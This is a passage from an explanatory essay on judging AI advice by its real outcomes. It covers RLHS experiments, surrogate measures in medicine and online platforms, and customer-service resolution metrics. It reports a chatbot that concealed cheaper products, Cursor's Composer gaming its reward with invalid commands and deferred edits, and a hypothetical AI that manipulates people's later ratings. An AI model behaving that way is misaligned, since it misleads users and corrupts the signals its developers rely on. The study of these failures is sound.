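- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product ÷ the price the customer paid

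A customer who pays $1,860 for an 8K television when another costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

The chatbots were first trained with a larger language model playing the customers. In one version, training on immediate ratings pushed satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. When the simulated customers learned whether their purchase met the requirement before rating the chatbot, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18.

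Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned half to each of the two differently trained chatbots. Participants could ask about the feature they needed and about prices, then bought something or left. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether their purchase was suitable. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return their purchase, which the researchers counted as regret.

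| | Ordinary RLHF | RLHS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer could not have told the two chatbots apart from their immediate ratings alone, but the ratings differed widely once people knew what they had bought. Immediate ratings were correlated with true utility for the RLHS chatbot but showed no detectable correlation for the other, as Goodhart's law would suggest.

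The participants spent about five minutes pursuing a requirement the researchers had given them, then read the result on a screen without paying for a television or watching one. The chatbots used models with about eight billion parameters, very small by current standards, and a stronger model may fail differently. True utility also measures an outcome rather than a benefit in the sense used for the tenants, because no group shopped without a chatbot for comparison. The experiment is still good evidence that the timing of the rating matters in training, at least when a buyer's mistake is obvious once pointed out.

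### Good advice that ends badly

A tenant may get excellent advice and still lose her deposit because her landlord goes bankrupt. If she then rates the advice poorly, a developer could train the AI to avoid giving such advice.

People judge decisions partly by how they turn out, a tendency called *outcome bias*. In five studies in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), students read descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, along with their results. The students knew everything relevant that the decision-maker had known, yet they rated the same thinking as better when the result was good. The first study had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 and found the bias again. *Even seasoned pilots fall prey to outcome bias* (Dolan, 2024) reports the same tendency among experienced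 pilots, so expertise does not remove it.

With enough ratings, luck largely cancels out. Suppose a polite letter recovers the deposit for 70% of tenants and a threatening one for 60%. If a developer compares one tenant who sent the polite letter with one who sent the threatening letter, there is a 28% chance that only the polite letter succeeds and an 18% chance that only the threatening one does. So when the results differ, the threatening letter does better about 39% of the time. With 1,000 tenants in each group, it would almost never do better. Delayed ratings therefore need larger samples than ratings of something a person can see at once, but luck does not systematically favour bad advice.

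Averaging delayed ratings works less well for rare disasters. If a piece of financial advice earns most people a little money and ruins one in 10,000, nearly all the ratings will be good.

### Judgement after the fact

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to believe, after learning a result, that one could have predicted it. A tenant whose landlord refuses to pay may decide that the AI should obviously have told her to go to court, even though nothing she had told it suggested that. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish hindsight bias from better judgement or changed expectations, because they did not measure how the tasks turned out.

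Hindsight can distort an answer to "Was the advice sensible?" much more easily than an answer to "Did you get your deposit back?" Someone who hasn't been told the result, and who sees only what the AI knew at the time, is better placed to judge whether the advice was sensible. It also helps to record what the person expects during the first conversation, before their memory of it changes. Both questions are useful, since a developer may want to know whether the advice was reasonable or whether people ended up better off.

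### When the simulation is wrong

RLHS depends on the accuracy of its simulated results. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the AI no reason to mislead people, because nothing the AI says can change the simulated result. When they repeated the training with the chatbot's own model as the simulator, which is much smaller than the original one, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

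That is reassuring about honesty but not about the quality of the advice. A simulator that wrongly predicts that landlords will give in to threats will train even an honest AI to recommend threats. The shop was also unusually easy to simulate because a table listed every product's features, and no such table exists for landlords or marriages. In a check on ten shopping scenarios, the simulated customers' preference matched the majority of real people every time, but this is weak evidence that a simulator can predict what happens to someone over a year.

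Further training can also make a good simulator less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a language model that estimated the chance of a push ending in a hazard, with an error of 2.4 percentage points in new layouts. The researchers then trained it on comparisons from a truthful judge, using the formula commonly used for preference models. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of its probability onto outcomes that never occur in the given situations, so safe pushes were held back. Training on the outcomes themselves moved at most 1.4 points. Developers who use RLHS should therefore keep the simulator out of preference training and check its predictions against real events.

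### Training on what really happened

Some developers have begun to train on real results. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained a model on 5,120 questions about news events that had already been settled, while hiding everything published after the date of each forecast. The model gave a probability p that the event would happen, and its reward was

log p if it happened, log (1 − p) if it did not

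On average, this rule rewards a model for stating the right odds, even though the less likely result sometimes occurs. If 60% of landlords pay after a letter, an AI that says 60% scores −0.67 on average, while one that says 95% scores −1.23. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, training cut the model's average squared error by 27% and roughly halved the gap between its stated confidence and how often it was right. The trained model also beat a model of the same generation with about seven times as many parameters.

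Turtel and colleagues did not have to wait for any of these events, because a forecast doesn't change an election. But advice can change what happens to a tenant, and records of past tenants show only what happened after the letters they sent. To find out what happens after a letter the AI has only just learned to write, a developer has to give the new advice to someone and wait.

The company behind the code editor Cursor does this for programming, where the wait is short. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company releases a version of its coding model, turns users' reactions into rewards, trains the model on them and releases the next version, sometimes within five hours. In a comparison among real users, the AI's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.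 Most of these reactions come within an hour of an edit, so they reflect whether a programmer kept the code but not whether it caused a fault months later.

For personal advice, developers have published much less. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term", but gave no method or results. No published work appears to have trained a chatbot on what happened to real people weeks after they took its advice about their health, money or relationships.

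### Harm that nobody discovers

A delayed rating helps only if the person has learned something in the meantime. Some Claude users who had adopted false beliefs still rated the conversation highly, and they might do the same a year later if nobody had corrected them.

RLHS has the same weakness. Liang and colleagues give the example of a customer who needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, one at $950 and one at $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight told the customer that only the $950 one met the requirement, and the customer bought it. The dishwasher was suitable, so the customer had no reason to complain and would not have learned from the result that the other one was $180 cheaper. The training had taught the chatbot not to lie about the product a customer bought, but it could still hide alternatives the customer had missed.

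In a simulation, researchers can address this by showing the rater everything, including the products the customer rejected. When Liang and colleagues did so, ratings and true utility rose together. Outside a simulation, nobody has all this information, but a researcher can still tell people things they would not find out alone, such as how much similar tenants recovered, before asking them to rate the advice again. If the advice left someone with a false belief, somebody else has to check the facts, because the person can't report an error they don't know about.

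### An AI that manages the later rating

If developers reward models for delayed ratings, models may learn to influence those ratings too. An AI could predict a poor result so that an average one comes as a relief, or persuade the tenant afterwards that £200 out of £1,000 was a great result. An assistant that remembers past conversations would have weeks to do this. RLHS protects the simulated result from the AI's influence, but the person who rates it has still read the whole conversation and may have come to like the chatbot.

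There is no direct evidence yet of a model managing people's feelings in this way, but Cursor's experience shows how easily a model can learn to exploit gaps in a later signal. At first the company discarded examples in which Composer, its coding model, issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. They argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, which is plausible for code that has to run but less so for advice whose faults the user can't see.

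This gives developers another reason to have someone other than the AI ask the questions, and to ask about facts as well as feelings. A chatbot can more easily persuade a widower that he is content than that his friends visited on Sunday.

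## Stand-in measures for outcomes that come late

A researcher can ask the widower next week whether his friends visited, but it may take years to learn whether advice about changing careers was good. Developers who can't wait that long use a *stand-in measure*, something they can observe quickly in place of an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. For example, they may count how many people return to the chatbot.

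Medical researchers call such a measure a *surrogate*. They may record blood pressure instead of waiting for strokes, or check whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. According to Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, between 17% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

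### Fewer irregular heartbeats and more deaths

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Researchers admitted only patients whose irregular heartbeats a drug could suppress, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

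| | Drug | Placebo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from an irregular heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| **All deaths** | **63 (8.3%)** | **26 (3.5%)** |

A doctor who looked only at heartbeats would have thought the drugs were working. Fainting, heart failure and further non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so those warning signs would not have helped either. The researchers stopped using the two drugs because of the deaths, which they could not explain.

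### What a stand-in has to predict

People with more irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so the stand-in was correlated with the outcome. But the help's effect on a stand-in also has to predict its effect on the outcome.

The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for stand-in measures in 1989. The stand-in must predict the outcome, and once we know a person's result on the stand-in, knowing which treatment they had must not improve our prediction. By Prentice's definition, quoted in *Informed decision‐making*, a test for an effect on the stand-in is then also a valid test for an effect on the outcome. Suppression of irregular heartbeats failed this criterion in CAST. If the drugs had affected survival only by suppressing irregular beats, the patients who took them should have died less often than those on placebo.

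Researchers often apply a more practical test to a set of past trials, asking whether the treatments that improved the stand-in most also improved the outcome most. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Among patients given drug treatment before surgery, those with no cancer left by the time of the operation relapse or die at less than half the rate of the others. Yet across 12 trials, a treatment's effect on how many patients had no cancer left at surgery explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapses and deaths.

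The second stand-in is how long patients live without the cancer returning, which Buyse and colleagues tested in trials of treatment after surgery for one type of breast cancer. In eight trials, treatments' effects on this measure explained 85% of the variation in their effects on survival. It takes about six years for a fifth of these patients to relapse or die, but 13 years for a fifth to die, so a good stand-in can save years.

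A stand-in can predict how patients will do without predicting a treatment's effect, because patients with milder disease tend to do well on both the stand-in and the later outcome whatever treatment they get. Doctors may also respond to a bad early result with stronger treatment, which narrows the later gap between the groups. In advanced bowel cancer, one stand-in, the time before the disease got worse, explained 98% of the variation in ten early trials but 46% in a later set of 22. Buyse and colleagues suggest the link weakened because doctors had more treatments to offer once the disease had got worse.

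### Combining several early signs

One early sign rarely captures everything that help does. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early signs into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome.

Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its AI helps more tenants recover their deposits within six months. After a week, the company can see only two early signs: whether each tenant has sent a letter and whether the landlord has replied. It first uses records of past tenants to estimate how much each sign raises the predicted chance of recovering a deposit, with the other sign held fixed. It then randomly assigns new tenants to the old or new version and measures how much the new version changes how often each sign occurs.

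| Early sign | Change with the new version | Difference the sign makes in past records | Predicted effect on deposits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant has sent a letter | +10 points | 20 points | +2.0 points |
| Landlord has replied | +5 points | 30 points | +1.5 points |
| **Total** | | | **+3.5 points** |

The past records don't have to include anyone who used the new version, but the prediction relies on three assumptions. First, the tenants using each version must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, the signs must meet Prentice's criterion, which means the new version can't affect deposits in any way that the two signs miss. This assumption would fail if the new version wrote ruder letters that provoked quick refusals, because more landlords would reply and the prediction would rise while fewer tenants got their money. Third, the signs must predict the outcome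 as well now as they did in the records, which would be false if a new law had since made deposits harder to recover.

The records may also exaggerate how much a letter helps, because organised tenants are more likely both to send letters and to win for other reasons. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that this can happen even if the help affects the outcome only through the early signs.

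Using more stand-in measures usually makes the method safer. Athey and colleagues give the example of predicting purchases from clicks on advertisements. Clicks are a good guide when the advertisements are informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website reduces the error.

"The Surrogate Index" tests a way of predicting a programme's long-term effects from early results, using data from a job-training programme in California. It sets aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and predicts them from people's first 18 months there, using records from three other sites to link early results to later ones. The predicted effect on employment over nine years was close to the effect measured from the actual long-term results, and its standard error was 35% smaller. A company that has only early signs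 from its new users and outcomes from its old ones can't run this check, because the check requires some people for whom the company knows both the version of the AI they used and the eventual outcome.

### Return visits and time spent

If people keep returning to a chatbot, they probably get something they want from it. In a 2025 statement on what it optimises ChatGPT for, OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that daily, weekly or monthly return visits show that ChatGPT is useful.

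Return visits are an ambiguous sign of benefit. A tenant may come back for another letter if the first one failed, and may have no reason to return if she got her deposit back. Time spent is just as ambiguous. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), which tested AI agents on simulated complaints, found that an agent could keep a customer talking for many turns without getting any closer to a solution. The French adults who talked to an AI for a month enjoyed the conversations but ended up lonelier than the comparison group.

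Online platforms have tested early use more thoroughly than any other stand-in discussed here. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 Netflix experiments. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. The predictions were less good at finding successes, identifying 79% of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results by one estimate and 65% by another.

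*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts agreed that the early and late effects of a change rarely point in opposite directions, except when the change affects the quality of content. For instance, Facebook took a random group of users and weakened the parts of their ranking system that held back low-quality posts such as clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube instead ranked trashy videos lower, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks but more than the comparison group after three months.

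Making an AI more flattering is arguably a change in quality of this kind, so early use may be an especially unreliable way to detect it. The long-term outcome in all these experiments was also a form of use. They show that early use often predicts later use, which a platform's business depends on, but not that later use benefits people.

### Counting customers as "resolved"

Companies that sell AI agents for customer service often report how many conversations the agent "resolved", and some charge by that number. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a help page from the software company Intercom, sets out the rules for its agent, Fin. Intercom charges $0.99 for a resolution, which means that the customer either confirmed that Fin's last answer helped or left without asking for more help. The page says that a frustrated customer who leaves after an answer counts as an "assumed resolution", and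 that Intercom charges for it. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, and it cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help.

A customer who starts a new conversation is harder to detect. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a post on Intercom's forum, a user of the software asked for a report that would count these customers. Even that report would miss customers who gave up without making contact again.

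In an invented example, a company has an old and a new version of its AI agent, and the new version hides the button for reaching a person.

| Of 100 chats | Old version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem solved, no further contact | 50 | 45 |
| Customer gave up, no further contact | 30 | 45 |
| Customer asked for more help | 20 | 10 |
| **Counted as resolved** | **80** | **90** |

The count of quiet endings rises by 10 while the number of solved problems falls by 5. With either version, a chat that ends quietly is more likely to be a success than one where the customer asks for more help, so quiet endings are still correlated with success. The count fails as a stand-in because the new version raises it by making people give up. If the company assumed that 50 of every 80 quiet endings were still successes, it would estimate that the new version solved 56 problems per 100 chats,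 when it actually solved 45.

Zendesk, a competitor, objects in its marketing to counting timed-out chats as resolutions. It says it checks each resolution with fixed rules and then has an AI assess whether the conversation solved the problem. It also says it allows 72 hours for the customer to come back. But a Zendesk help page describes the AI as confirming that the reply was relevant, which is an easier test to pass because a relevant reply can still be wrong.

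A company can also raise its resolution rate by changing what counts as a resolution. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) separates "verified" resolutions, where further signs confirm a satisfactory result, from "contained" ones, where the AI handled the request without a person or any follow-up. Since 18 May 2026, the main resolution rate has included both. If 50 of 100 conversations are verified and 20 are contained, the rate rises from 50% to 70% with no change in the help. Zendesk warned customers that the rate might rise, and it still charges only for verified resolutions. It also shows the two kinds separately, so readers can work out the old rate.

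These documents define and check resolutions using the conversation and whether the customer came back to it. None reports later asking a random sample of customers whether their problem had stayed solved.

### Expert checklists

Experts can notice faults that users would miss. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 doctors wrote marking criteria for 5,000 health conversations. One criterion might be whether the answer tells the user to call an ambulance. An AI model then uses the criteria to mark other models' answers.

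This kind of *rubric*, or marking scheme, is good for checking whether an answer is accurate and includes the right warnings. It can't show whether a real patient would have mentioned the important symptom, understood the answer or followed it. OpenAI compared the marks the AI gave with the marks doctors gave, which checks the marking but not whether answers with better marks lead to better health.

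Trials with real people suggest that a model can score well on a rubric without improving patients' outcomes. In Bean and colleagues' trial, users never received much of the information the models could provide. At the Nairobi clinics, errors fell, but there was no clear improvement in how patients felt. To validate a rubric, researchers would need to randomly assign patients to models with different scores and see whether those with higher-scoring models did better.

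### AI judges reading transcripts

An AI can read every conversation, including the large majority users never rate. In *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026), an AI read about 70,000 customer-service conversations and judged whether each customer was satisfied and whether they had raised a specific problem. Customers' own ratings averaged about 4.6 out of 5 when the AI judged them satisfied and about 3.2 when it judged them dissatisfied.

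The judge was therefore a fair guide to ratings, but the comparison can't show how well it tracked outcomes. In the largest group, of nearly 44,000 conversations, customers raised a specific problem and still seemed satisfied, but some of those problems may have returned the next day.

Judging a person's state of mind from a transcript is harder still. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) discusses models that estimate someone's score on a psychological questionnaire from what they write. It warns that without proper validation, these estimates can be only weak approximations tied to a particular context.

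Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* calls it a conflict of interest when a vendor's AI handles a conversation, the same vendor's AI decides whether it succeeded, and the vendor charges based on that decision. Fin has a commercial reason to criticise its rivals, but the objection is sound. An agent can also easily make a transcript look better without helping anyone. If it ends by asking "Did that help?", some people will thank it out of politeness even though their problem remains.

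### Simulated users

Developers can also have one AI play the user while another gives the help. This lets them repeat the same conversation with every new version and test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk.

*LifeSim* (Duan, Huang and Wei, 2026) simulated 120 users who each went through ten events, such as needing help with a problem at a particular time and place. GPT-5 scored 77 out of 100 for meeting needs the users stated and 49 for meeting needs they only implied. Three of the models being tested also did the scoring, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, played the users too. If Qwen3-32B has a mistaken idea of what people want, the mistake could affect how it plays the users, helps them and scores the help.

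Researchers have mostly checked whether simulations are plausible. Duan and colleagues had the scenarios checked by hand for logical consistency, and in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, people rated how realistic the simulated customers were. But a simulated customer who sounds real may still be unusually patient or clear, and Bean and colleagues' simulated patients got better results than real people did.

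A stronger check would be to simulate an experiment whose real result is already known. If real tenants did better with version A than with version B, simulated tenants should too. The experiment must not be in the simulating model's training data, or the model may simply reproduce the known result.

### Following up a random sample

A company can't follow up every conversation for months. It can instead record stand-in measures for all conversations, find out the outcomes for a random sample, and use that sample to check whether the stand-ins still predict the outcomes.

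In the customer-service example, the company would randomly assign customers to the two versions. A week later it would ask a random sample from each group whether the problem was solved, including people who had left without a word. Reliably distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 45% one takes about 1,600 replies per version. If half the people reply, the company has to ask 3,200 per version, and it can phone a random sample of those who didn't reply to find out how they differ. For a career question, it would have to ask again after a year.

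*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes part of this arrangement in a live customer-service agent. The developers tracked how much work the agent did without human help and how satisfied customers were, and had experts check samples of its conversations. The experts found at least one error in 9.3% of conversations with the new agent, compared with 25.9% in the comparison group. They judged whether the agent's replies and actions met customers' needs, but the company would still have to ask customers what happened afterwards.

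A single follow-up isn't enough, because the link between the stand-in and the later outcome can break once a company starts trying to raise the stand-in (another case of Goodhart's law). One expert quoted by Sigerson and colleagues gave the example of a company that learns from past experiments that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. The company might then send everyone a notification on day 7. More people would open the app that day, but doing so would no longer predict activity on day 60 as well as it did before.

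The company therefore needs to recheck the link after each major change, and to compare effects across versions as the cancer researchers did across trials. But if one version happens to get unusually contented users, both the stand-in and the outcome will look better for that version, and the two will seem linked even if neither version had any effect. The remedy Sigerson and colleagues describe is to split each experiment's users at random and take the stand-in from one half and the outcome from the other.

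Some people also have to stay on the old version long enough for late effects to appear. The experts agreed that validating a stand-in requires at least some long experiments, though these are costly and may keep people from a better product. Companies tend to stop experiments that start badly, so their long experiments include few failures. To learn whether its stand-ins can detect harm, a company also has to follow up the users of the versions it abandoned.

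### What AI companies have said and published

AI companies have acknowledged that short-term reactions are not enough, but OpenAI's 2025 statements about long-term satisfaction and usefulness came without results.

In 2026, Mitchell and colleagues, a team led by Google researchers, proposed that developers treat a chatbot as an intervention and measure its effects on people over time. They want researchers to collect conversations along with repeated questionnaires and to use the results in training. Their proposal does not commit Google to doing this.

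Companies have helped publish some individual studies of outcomes, such as OpenAI's studies with MIT and with Penda Health, and Google's trial of its AI tutor. These studies are more informative than any count of return visits, but they don't show whether the measures companies track every day, such as return visits or thumbs up, would have predicted the same results.
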